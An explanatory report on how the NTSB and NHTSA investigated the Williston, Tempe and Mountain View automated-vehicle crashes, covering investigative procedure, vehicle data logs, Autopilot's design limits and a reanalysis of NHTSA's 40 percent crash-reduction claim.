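# How transportation safety boards investigated crashes of automated vehicles

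## How the NTSB investigates a road crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping, was steering the car and maintaining its speed. In March 2018 two more people died within five days of each other. In Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's software hit and killed a pedestrian as she crossed the road. In Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X into a damaged barrier, killing the driver. Crash investigators had long experience with drivers, brakes and road surfaces, but in these cases they also had to explain a decision made by software.

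The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crashes, is an independent federal agency that dates from 1967 and covers accidents in aviation, rail, shipping, pipelines and road transport. It has about 400 employees and five Board members, whom the President appoints. The NTSB says it is separate from the Department of Transportation because it must often examine what part a department agency played in an accident. All three investigations ended with recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department that regulates vehicle safety.

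### From launch to probable cause

The U.S. Code requires the Board to investigate every civil aircraft accident, but only the highway accidents it selects. How many it selects is unclear. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* reports about 60 investigations a year across all modes outside aviation, while its *The Party System* reports about 500. By either figure, the Board investigates a tiny share of road crashes.

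The NTSB usually decides to launch an investigation immediately after a crash, but it sometimes joins after another authority's inquiry has revealed a wider safety issue, as it did with the Williston crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the Board learned the circumstances of that crash only when NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 28 June, more than seven weeks after the driver's death.

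Once the agency launches, a "Go Team" of specialists on rotating duty travels to the scene under an investigator-in-charge. Each specialist heads a working group in one field. The NTSB says the team for a highway crash includes a highway engineer and a mechanical expert on trucks or buses, and that specialists in weather, human performance and survival factors attend accidents of every kind. Human performance covers fatigue, drugs, training, workload and the design of the equipment a person was using. Equipment design mattered a good deal in crashes of partly automated cars. By the time of the Tempe crash, the agency had adapted this scheme to automated vehicles, and the public file on that crash contains separate factual reports on vehicle automation and on the onboard cameras and data recorders.

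Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), NTSB investigators may enter the property where a crash happened, take possession of wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, including for personal electronic devices, that a federal court can enforce. The NTSB has first right of access to the wreckage. It alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it, so a manufacturer or another federal agency cannot decide for itself when or how to examine a crashed car's computer.

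The NTSB often lacks the knowledge to interpret the evidence it has seized, so it relies on the party system. The investigator-in-charge may admit an organisation as a party if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical staff. In a road crash, parties can include the carmaker, a state highway department or a police force. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to be a party, and parties may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Their representatives sign an agreement and work under the NTSB's direction. They must hand over what they learn, and if a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator-in-charge and supply the findings.

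In return, a party gets access to the investigation and may pass information to staff who need it to fix a safety problem. It may not release investigative information to the public before the NTSB does, unless the investigator-in-charge approves. The NTSB can suspend or expel a party that withholds information or disrupts the work. Tesla lost its party status in the Mountain View investigation in a dispute over releasing information to the public.

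A company asked to help find out whether its own product contributed to a death has a conflict of interest, so the rules limit its role. Parties help collect facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, but they take no part in the analysis. They may submit their own proposed findings and probable cause, which the NTSB publishes in the docket, the public file of the investigation, where anyone can compare them with the Board's conclusions. These rules guard fairly well against a company slanting the interpretation. They work less well when investigators don't know which data exist, because a subpoena is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask for. That risk is greater with a carmaker's private software logs than with aircraft recorders, which follow common standards.

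The NTSB may disclose confidential commercial information, including trade secrets, when needed to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, provided it gives the company at least ten days' notice. Without that power, the Board could hardly have published a second-by-second account of what a developer's software detected.

After the field work, the NTSB issues a preliminary report containing only facts. An investigative hearing may follow, according to an agency presentation on the process (NTSB, 2022). Hearings are only for gathering evidence, so witnesses testify but the Board does not deliberate. The agency then opens the docket, and its staff analyse the evidence and draft a report. The Board members debate the draft in a public meeting, which parties and families may watch but not speak at. In smaller cases, an office director can approve the report instead. The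 agency aims to finish in 12 to 24 months and did so in all three core cases, taking 16 months for Williston, 20 for Tempe and 23 for Mountain View. Since 2024, the Board has had to explain to Congress why any report takes more than two years.

The final report states findings, a probable cause and usually contributing factors, which rank below the probable cause but which the Board believes helped cause the crash or worsen its outcome. The analysis also rules out possible causes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on the Tempe crash, rules out the operator's licensing and experience, her impairment or fatigue, and the car's mechanical condition in its first finding.

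### What the Board may not do

Under 49 CFR 831.4, NTSB investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and are not conducted to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. A statute, 49 USC 1154(b), also bars the use of any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from a matter mentioned in the report. A plaintiff who wants to prove the same facts has to use other evidence.

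The rationale for these rules is that people and companies will speak more freely to investigators whose conclusions cannot be used against them in a lawsuit. But the regulation separates cause from blame more clearly than the reports do. The Tempe report gives the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment", which most readers would take as a judgement on the operator. The Board uses "probable cause" for an event without which the death would probably not have happened. Courts decide whether she broke the law or owed anyone money.

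The Board also cannot order anyone to change anything. Suffern and Birch (2019), in *NTSB Investigations and the Party Process*, describe it as having "no regulatory authority". It issues recommendations and then lobbies for them. When a recommendation is addressed to the Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code requires a written answer within 90 days, but the Secretary may refuse. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) repeats that deadline and sets a shorter one, 30 days, for urgent recommendations. The same section of the Code does not require carmakers to answer the recommendations they receive.

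NHTSA, by contrast, sets the federal safety standards for vehicles, looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and can force a manufacturer to recall every affected car. Its investigations therefore focus on a product line, while the NTSB's focus on a particular crash. After Williston, NHTSA examined the automatic emergency braking and Autopilot systems of Tesla's Models S and X across three model years, while the NTSB examined how one driver had come to use Autopilot as he did on one road. The NTSB can also consider things that a defect investigation would normally leave alone, such as the layout of the road, an employer's practices or NHTSA's own inaction. The two agencies can reach conclusions about the same crash that seem to conflict but do not, because a design can help to cause a crash without meeting the legal test for a defect.

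The NTSB may investigate a crash at the same time as police, who look for offences. Until 2024 the U.S. Code had the NTSB investigate selected highway accidents "in cooperation with a State". The wording is now "concurrent with any State investigation", and the Code requires both sides to ensure that each has timely access to the information it needs, including for criminal enforcement. NTSB investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General finds reason to think that an intentional crime caused the accident, in which case the Federal Bureau of Investigation takes the lead.

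In practice, the police and the NTSB share evidence. Tempe police calculated that the Uber vehicle could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road (g is the acceleration due to gravity), and the NTSB's report relies on their figure. Ten days after the Williston crash, the Florida Highway Patrol recorded an interview with a motorist who had been following the truck. NTSB investigators, who arrived late, spoke to the same man in July.

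### Levels of automation

To determine whether a driver or a system failed, investigators first need to know what each was supposed to do. The usual terms come from SAE International, a professional association that writes engineering standards. Its levels run from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the Mountain View report, applies these levels to Tesla's systems. Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, and automatic steering are each Level 1 when used alone. Autopilot runs both together, which makes it Level 2, or partial driving automation. The driver of a Level 2 car must watch the traffic, understand the system's limits and be ready to take over at any moment.

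At Level 3 and above, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system asks. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe state without help, but only under certain conditions. At Level 5, it can do so wherever a human could drive.

These levels describe an intended division of labour, not how well a system performs or whether the person is paying attention. Uber's software was an ADS because it changed lanes, turned and stopped at lights by itself. It was still under development, so Uber put an operator in the driver's seat and told her to watch the road and keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her duties were therefore much like those of a Tesla owner using Autopilot, even though the two systems are at different levels.

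A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as roads, speeds and weather. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of routes that the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, and in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The software enforced only some of these limits. It would not engage away from a mapped route, but the operator had to judge the weather. Investigators need to distinguish limits that the car enforces from those that are only stated in the manual, because people can ignore a limit that isn't enforced.

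### From sensor to brake

The NTSB described each stage by which the software in Uber's test vehicle turned reflected light and radio waves into a command to the brakes. A lidar unit on the roof timed the return of laser pulses to locate objects in all directions, with a range of over 100 metres. Eight radars did much the same with radio waves, switching between a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65. Eleven cameras covered every direction, and a forward camera read traffic signs and lights. The software combined all these data into a continually updated model of the surroundings, and located the car on its route by comparing the sensor data with a stored map.

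Within that model, the software first detected that something was there. It then tracked the object, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The next stage, path prediction, depended on this classification. The system assigned most classified objects a goal typical of their type (a vehicle in a traffic lane would presumably continue along that lane) and combined the goal with the object's previous positions to generate several possible trajectories. In the last stage, planning, the software adjusted the steering or speed if a predicted path crossed the car's own. These adjustments were normally small, but in an emergency the software used a separate set of rules about when and how hard to brake.

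A mistake early in this chain affects every later stage. If the prediction stage wrongly puts a person in the next lane, the planner detects no conflict and doesn't command the car to brake, even if the brakes work perfectly. So when a car fails to slow down, investigators have to work backwards to find out whether the planner failed to brake for a hazard it had recognised or an earlier stage failed to pass the hazard on to it. They have to answer the same question for a Level 2 system, although its task is simpler, mostly following lane markings and the vehicle ahead.

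Developers typically train the perception stages by feeding a neural network large numbers of labelled images or lidar scans and adjusting it until it can tell a bicycle from a car. Path prediction may be learned, written by hand or a mixture. In the 2016 to 2018 generation of systems, engineers generally wrote the planning and braking rules themselves, though some later designs train a single network to do most of these steps. Crash investigators can read a hand-written rule and ask who approved it. A trained classifier has no line of code that shows why it mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle, but investigators can examine its moment-by-moment output if the car recorded it.

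### What an ordinary recorder keeps

Most modern cars carry an event data recorder (EDR), usually in the module that controls the airbags. The US rule on these devices, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require carmakers to install one, but it specifies what a recorder must store. Under the version in force at the time of the three crashes, a recorder had to store the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle and whether the brake was on, sampled twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. It also had to store the change in velocity during the impact, the driver's seat-belt status and the timing of the airbags. The rule covered steering input only if the carmaker chose to record it.

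Data in the Part 563 format do not show whether a person or a program was driving. A falling speed looks the same whichever one is braking. An accelerator pedal at rest while a car holds 74 mph, the Tesla's speed at Williston, would suggest some form of cruise control, but it would not show whether the car was also steering itself, whether it had warned the driver, or what its sensors had detected. The five-second recording is also too short. Uber's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, so even a perfect Part 563 record would have begun after the software's first error. The recorder may also save nothing in such a crash, because an abrupt change in the vehicle's own speed normally triggers it, and a pedestrian is too light to slow a large car by much.

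The NTSB's Williston and Mountain View reports both named the recording of automation data as a safety issue. NTSB investigators had to work from records that the companies had designed for their own purposes. They used performance data downloaded from the two Teslas and, for the Tempe crash, the logs and video that Uber kept to develop its software and monitor its operators.

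## Williston, 2016: reconstructing a crash from the carmaker's log

The Williston crash happened at 4:36 on a clear, dry Saturday afternoon on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide median. A truck heading west with a 53-foot refrigerated trailer turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The Tesla, heading east at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, struck the right side of the trailer and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, but slowed the car by only about 10 mph. The car continued through a drainage culvert and two wire fences, broke a utility pole and stopped in a front yard about 910 feet from the trailer. The airbags inflated only when the car hit the pole, 8.4 seconds after the first impact. The truck driver was unhurt.

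By the time the NTSB sent a team to investigate, the Tesla's own log was by far the best record left of the crash. Tesla had reported the crash to NHTSA, which sent a field team on 22 June and opened a defect investigation six days later. That investigation alerted the NTSB, whose team set out on 13 July, 67 days after the crash. By then the truck's tractor was back at work, so NTSB investigators never examined it, and its owner had sold the trailer to a salvage yard. The tractor's engine controller could also have supplied data, but someone moved the tractor the day after the crash, and some of the data on its operation at the time became unavailable.

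### Getting the data out of the car

A control unit in the Model S, called the gateway, passed messages among the car's computers. While the car was on, the gateway continually copied some of these messages to a removable SD card. They included the car's speed, steering angle, pedal positions, Autopilot status and distance to the vehicle ahead. The gateway logged some values once a second and others only when they changed, and it stamped each entry with a time derived from GPS. The card normally kept these entries for the life of the car.

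The car uploaded its log to Tesla only from time to time, so entries recorded since the last upload existed only in the car. Tesla could recover them by forcing an upload over the air, connecting maintenance equipment to the car, or removing the card and reading it directly. If the car was badly damaged, removing the card might be the only option.

According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), the report of the agency's field team, a Tesla representative took apart the central display of the Williston car to reach a memory card during a joint inspection with the police. The field team had not yet heard of the crash. Its investigator also compared police photographs with the car and noticed that a circuit board about four inches square appeared to be missing. The NTSB has the exclusive right to decide how anyone extracts data from a wreck, but that right had little effect here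 because Tesla had the data weeks before the Board began its investigation.

The card held about 510 megabytes in 87 files, according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a trade-press summary of the Board's factual report on the system. Most of the files were in a binary format that only Tesla's in-house software could convert. The car had no Part 563 event data recorder, and no commercial tool could read its log. NHTSA's investigator therefore worked from a converted spreadsheet copy.

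The NTSB selected the variables it considered relevant from the hundreds that the car could record. Tesla then queried a copy of the card's data on its own servers and supplied 53 variables and 42 distinct error messages, covering 42 hours before the crash. Tesla also converted the results into ordinary units and helped interpret them. The NTSB concluded that nobody could independently analyse or verify data of this kind without the manufacturer's involvement.

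The card also held eight images from the forward camera, but they came from an earlier, unrelated event. Electronic Design explains that the car saved images only when forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking activated, and neither did at Williston. When one did activate, the car kept eight frames, one second apart, centred on that moment. This design was poorly suited to crash investigation because the car saved no images of a hazard it had failed to detect.

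Investigators could still check part of Tesla's data against physical evidence. The log contained two groups of crash alerts about nine seconds apart, and the car averaged 60 mph between them, which put the impacts about 790 feet apart. NHTSA's investigator found that this matched the distance measured at the site from the trailer impact to the broken pole. The investigator also used the log to reject a witness's claim that the Tesla had overtaken her about a mile before the junction while she was driving at 85 mph. The log showed the Tesla holding 74 mph for nearly two minutes before the crash, and at that speed it would have covered the last mile in about 49 seconds.

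The site measurements are good evidence for the recorded speeds and times, but they cannot confirm the entries about what the car detected, because radar echoes leave no physical trace at the site.

### The last two minutes

The driver had set out from Cedar Key, on the Gulf coast, at 3:55. In the small town of Bronson, about 6.2 minutes before the crash, he switched on Autosteer for the last time. He then raised the cruise speed from 47 mph to 65, 70 and then 74.

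About two minutes before the crash, another vehicle appeared 61 feet ahead of the Tesla, travelling about 11 mph faster. It had presumably just overtaken. While it was pulling away, at 4:34:21, the driver raised the cruise speed to 74 mph. This was his last recorded input, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The other vehicle soon passed out of detection, and for the final 95 seconds the log shows no vehicle ahead. (NHTSA's figure is 98 seconds.)

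About 9.7 seconds before impact, the motors began to deliver less torque because the car had started down a gentle slope towards the junction. Over the last ten seconds its speed stayed between 73.9 and 74.1 mph. The accelerator was at zero, the brake was off and the steering wheel stayed within one degree of straight ahead. At 4:36:12.7 the log recorded many fault codes, including a report that the driver's door was open. NHTSA attributed that report to bending in the pillar behind the door.

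Evidence from outside Tesla also supports the finding that nobody braked. Investigators found no tyre marks on the road before the point of impact, and a motorist who saw the car approach said it never appeared to slow down (Mays, 2017, *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released*). The junction was in plain view, and the NTSB calculated that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other.

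### What a missing entry can prove

The log contains no sign that the car detected the truck. How much that proves depends on the car's rules for making log entries. For example, the car recorded the headlights' status only when it changed, and the last entry, about six hours before the trip began, was "off". Investigators could reasonably conclude that the headlights were off at the time of the crash, because switching them on would have produced a new entry.

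At the NTSB's request, Tesla searched for any message indicating that the driver had disabled forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking, and found none. It also reported no warning, no emergency braking and no detection of a stationary object in the car's path at or just before the impact. The NTSB concluded that both systems were available and that neither reacted. That inference is sound if Tesla's search was complete, but the Board could not repeat the search independently.

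It is harder to say why the systems did not react. Tesla had designed them to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. With adaptive cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that both the camera and the radar detected, even if the camera could not classify it as a vehicle. A trailer crossing the road might have met that condition. But the car would not have braked if either sensor missed the trailer or if the software discarded a detection, and the log would have looked the same in each case.

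Tesla said after the crash that Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky". This could plausibly explain why the camera missed the trailer, although the sun was high and behind the car. No image survives to test the explanation, and a bright sky would not explain why the radar failed to confirm an obstacle. The Board left Tesla's explanation out of its findings and relied on the more general point that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic.

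The wording of that finding became more cautious. When the Board announced its findings, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". The published report replaces "could not" with "did not", which fits the evidence better. A log can show that a system failed to respond on one occasion, but testing is needed to show whether it was capable of responding. In NHTSA's track tests, a Model S failed to respond effectively to crossing vehicles, which makes "could not" likely but doesn't quite prove it for this trailer.

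Investigators also had difficulty checking the truck driver's story against the Tesla's log. In a second interview, he told NHTSA's investigator that he had stopped in the median to let an eastbound vehicle pass before he pulled out. The Tesla had recorded no vehicle ahead for more than a minute and a half, but the log presumably covered only vehicles in the car's own lane and within sensor range. The investigator concluded that the other vehicle had probably been in the left lane or too far ahead to detect, or had never existed.

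When the car detected nothing ahead, the log recorded a distance of 204.6 metres. NHTSA's report treats this as the sensors' range, while Electronic Design gives it as the value that meant "no vehicle detected". The second reading is more likely, because the radar's specified range was only 160 metres (525 feet). The published accounts also differ on how many times the car detected a vehicle ahead during the trip. The trade-press summary gives six, and the NTSB's final report gives seven. Neither discrepancy changes the account of the crash, but outsiders could not open the log to resolve them.

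### A road outside the design limits

US-27A has junctions and private driveways, so vehicles regularly cross it. Limited-access roads have no crossing traffic because vehicles join and leave by ramps. The owner's manual described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", and another passage specified highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". The NTSB calls instructions like these soft constraints and distinguishes them from hard constraints, which the software enforces.

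The software in the crash car enforced some limits. Autopilot required a fastened seat belt, and Autosteer required visible lane markings. If the system could not determine the speed limit, it capped the cruise speed at 45 mph. On roads without a centre divider, the driver could set Autopilot to no more than 5 mph above the limit. The software classed roads with a divider as "preferred" and allowed speeds up to 90 mph on them. US-27A counted as preferred because it had a median, even though it was full of crossing traffic that Autopilot could not reliably handle.

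The driver had also used Autopilot on a less suitable road that afternoon. Tesla could not give the NTSB his route, but investigators worked out from his starting point, speeds and turns that he had taken State Road 24, which has two lanes and no divider. He had probably come to rely on the system. According to NHTSA, Tesla calculated that Autopilot was active for 81 percent of the miles the car covered after it received Autosteer in October 2015 (26,376 of 32,565). The car did not store its location with the log, so there is no way to tell from the log how many of those miles were on roads that the manual excluded.

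The Board treated this as a question about Autopilot's operational design domain. NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles applied the concept mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The Board argued that it was just as important at Level 2, where systems have more limitations, and found that the risk of misuse remains unless a system automatically restricts its use to suitable conditions. It noted that Autopilot already used GPS, commercial road data and camera readings of speed signs to identify the type of road. Tesla therefore had much of what it needed to prevent the system from engaging on unsuitable roads.

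Christopher Hart, a Board member, wrote a concurring statement, joined by the chairman, that answered the objection that the manual had told the driver what to do and that a Level 2 system leaves responsibility with him. Hart wrote that few owners read the manual, that those who do may forget or ignore it, and that some will experiment to see how far they can push the car. He also thought the warning ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway. He is right, and this slightly weakens the Board's claim that the driver used Autopilot on a road for which it was not intended. Only the manual's narrower passage about ramps clearly supports that claim.

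The finding concerns a general risk, and the Board did not claim to have shown that a road restriction would have saved this driver. A restriction probably would have helped, because he would have had to steer for himself as he approached the junction. But nobody could establish from the log why he was not paying attention, or whether he would have looked up.

### The recommendation and firmware 8

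In September 2017 the Board recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo add safeguards to limit the use of their Level 2 systems to the conditions those systems were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so.

On 23 September 2016, Tesla sent its cars a software update, firmware version 8, which shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel before Autopilot gave a warning. Under version 7.1, which the car that crashed was running, the first warning came after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. Under version 8, it came after three minutes on a preferred road if there was a vehicle ahead, and after two if there was not. A driver who drew three warnings also lost the use of Autosteer. According to the main text of the NTSB's report, this lockout lasted an hour or until the driver restarted the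 car, but according to an appendix it lasted for the rest of the trip.

The shorter interval would probably not have produced a warning in the final two minutes at Williston. Mays reports from the NTSB's public file that changing the cruise speed reset the hands-off timer, even if the driver never touched the wheel. The driver changed the cruise speed 111 seconds before the crash, and if version 8 kept the same rule, the next warning was due after 120 seconds at the earliest. The lockout would more likely have made a difference, since he had let the warnings progress to an audible chime six times during the trip. But version 8 still let a driver turn on Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, including US-27A, so Tesla had not made the change the Board later recommended.

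## NHTSA's defect investigation and the 40 percent claim

Eight months before the Board made that recommendation, NHTSA had closed its own investigation of Autopilot without finding a defect. The investigation, PE16-007, ran from 28 June 2016 to 19 January 2017 and covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars. NHTSA's closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), dealt with automatic emergency braking, how Autopilot informed and monitored the driver, data from other Tesla crashes, and Tesla's changes to its software.

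### Emergency braking and the industry standard

Tesla's emergency braking activated only when the camera and the radar agreed. The camera's software had been trained to recognise vehicles from images of their rear ends, not the side of a trailer. Tesla had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving along the road in the same direction as the car. On this account, each sensor could have missed or discarded the trailer at Williston whether or not the sky was bright. NHTSA inferred this from the design, and the car's log can't confirm it.

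Engineers kept the targets narrow to stop cars from braking for nothing. Unexpected braking can also lead to a defect investigation. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA spent four years on one such case before closing it because no hazard had been demonstrated. An industry research project that NHTSA sponsored had also tried crossing-path tests, and reported in 2011 that the systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all.

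NHTSA ran track tests soon after the Williston crash, using a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300. It tested both cars behind a stopped, a slower and a braking vehicle, with a person driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with lane-centring on as well. Both cars avoided a crash in most of these rear-end scenarios, and adaptive cruise control usually braked hard enough by itself. Neither car responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none said that its systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing traffic.

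Under this standard, a finding of "no defect" was almost automatic, because Tesla's emergency braking was as good as its competitors' and none of these systems was designed to handle a crash like the one in Williston. The standard was reasonable for a feature meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and a stricter one would have made every car with emergency braking defective. But it compared Tesla's emergency braking only with other manufacturers' systems, and in Williston the braking was just the backup for a driver who had stopped watching the road.

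### Why the two agencies could differ

A 1975 appeals court ruling against General Motors had established that a risk from foreseeable misuse by owners can count as a defect, so NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had anticipated. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. NHTSA concluded that the company's safeguards, chiefly the warnings to drivers who took their hands off the wheel, appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk. It called a distraction of more than seven seconds, as at Williston, "uncommon, but foreseeable".

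The agencies agreed on most of the facts. NHTSA wrote three times in its report that the system "does not prevent operation on any road types", and the Board later based its recommendation on that fact. But NHTSA was applying the legal test for a defect to a whole fleet, with a recall at stake, while the Board was explaining a single crash. NHTSA also stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

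NHTSA and the Board came closest to a real disagreement over misuse. NHTSA accepted warnings and a lockout as sufficient, while the Board found that the risk would remain until the software restricted where drivers could use Autopilot. NHTSA gave little support for its position, saying that Tesla had tested and validated its safeguards but giving no results. The agency later abandoned this part of its 2017 finding.

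### The 40 percent claim

The closing report also contained a statistic that drew far more attention than the track tests. NHTSA calculated the number of airbag-deployment crashes per mile driven before and after the cars received Autosteer, and reported that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

NHTSA did not publish the counts behind this claim. They are in a spreadsheet that the government released in 2018, which shows 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. That gives 1.33 and 0.81 deployments per million miles, a fall of 39 percent. (Another summary in the same file has slightly different totals, which give 38 percent.)

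Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted NHTSA's sentence on Twitter the same day as a "report highlight", and Bloomberg ran a headline calling Autopilot "vindicated". Insurance Journal (2019) also reports that Tesla promoted the finding.

Even if the figure had been right, it would not have shown that cars crashed less while Autosteer was steering. According to a footnote in NHTSA's report, the rates cover all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. Miles driven in a car whose owner never used Autosteer still counted as "after" if the system was installed. To measure the effect of use, NHTSA would have needed to know whether the system was on during each mile and each crash. Some of the "before" miles also predated forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Tesla had introduced before Autosteer, so those features could have contributed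 to any difference in crash rates.

### The missing miles

Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, requested the underlying data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017. It had received no decision by that June, so it sued the Department of Transportation. NHTSA then refused the request because it said disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After an adverse court opinion, the government released the data on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company published its analysis as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The company says it had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors and that nobody else funded the work.

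To divide a car's mileage into before and after, NHTSA needed its odometer reading at installation. It asked Tesla for that reading, but Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the next one after it instead. NHTSA knew the installation mileage only when these two readings were identical. If they differed or one was missing, it could not assign some of the miles to either period and left them out.

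Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before Autosteer is installed and 10,000 after, with 10 airbag deployments in each period. The true rate is 1 per million miles in both periods. If half the cars have no mileage reading from before installation, and an analyst enters their earlier mileage as zero but still counts their crashes, the earlier rate becomes 10 deployments in 5 million miles, or 2 per million. The later rate is still 1 per million, so Autosteer seems to have halved the crash rate even though the true rate stayed the same.

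The real data had the same problem, as the totals from Quality Control Systems Corp. show:

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag deployments and miles before | Airbag deployments and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
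| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

Eighteen of the 86 earlier deployments happened in cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles. Removing those 18 cuts the apparent fall from 39 percent to 22 percent.

The cars with a gap between readings are a further problem, because the miles in the gap come to 2.6 times the earlier miles that NHTSA counted for them. If the cars drove all the gap miles before installation, the rate in this group rose from about 0.44 to 0.71 per million miles. If they drove them all afterwards, it fell from 1.59 to 0.37. The actual change is somewhere between these two results, but the data aren't sufficient to determine where. However, the analysis found most of the missing miles in cars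 with very few recorded earlier miles, which suggests that NHTSA undercounted the earlier period more.

Only the 5,714 cars with identical readings have complete mileage. Their rate rose 59 percent after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

### How much the small subset can show

This result does not establish that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The subset covers 13 percent of the fleet and 96 airbag deployments, and it is not a random sample. Nobody has explained why these cars had exact mileage readings when most did not. The data also leave out cars scrapped before Autosteer became available, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was. Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out this bias and said that it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

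The company also fitted a statistical model, which put the odds of an airbag deployment 2.4 times higher after installation. The 59 percent figure is more reliable. The same cars had 32 deployments before installation and 64 after, so the raw odds doubled, and adjusting for the greater distance driven afterwards should have lowered that ratio. The model's ratio was higher because it estimated that cars driven further were less likely to have a deployment. The company acknowledged that this was strange and suggested that the data might be inaccurate, or that crashed cars might have covered fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs.

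NHTSA's data could not show whether crashes became more or less common once cars had Autosteer. NHTSA could have made a better comparison by asking Tesla for the crash rates of the same models without Autopilot over the same period. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body cited in the reanalysis, used insurance records instead. It found 13 percent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

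By May 2018, before it released the data, NHTSA was calling its own assessment of the crash rates "cursory". When the reanalysis came out, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Tesla had not publicly objected to the release of the data. A critic in The Drive argued that the 40 percent claim had ended any momentum towards regulating Autopilot. That is hard to prove, and the no-defect finding would probably have had a similar effect without the statistic.

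### The later investigations

NHTSA opened another investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021, covering an estimated 765,000 cars. The opening document, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), reports 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall.

By 2022, NHTSA had evidence that drivers could satisfy Autopilot's monitoring system without watching the road, which undermined the safeguard the agency had accepted in 2017. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the emergency scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact in the crashes with video. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.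 Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning about attention before the final minute.

NHTSA now wrote that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly when the misuse is foreseeable. The 2017 report had already cited the 1975 ruling behind this principle, but NHTSA now had crash records it could use to test Tesla's safeguards.

The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, the data were inadequate or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency sorted the other 467 into three groups:

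- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path
- 145 in which the car left a slippery road
- 111 in which the driver had switched off Autosteer without meaning to

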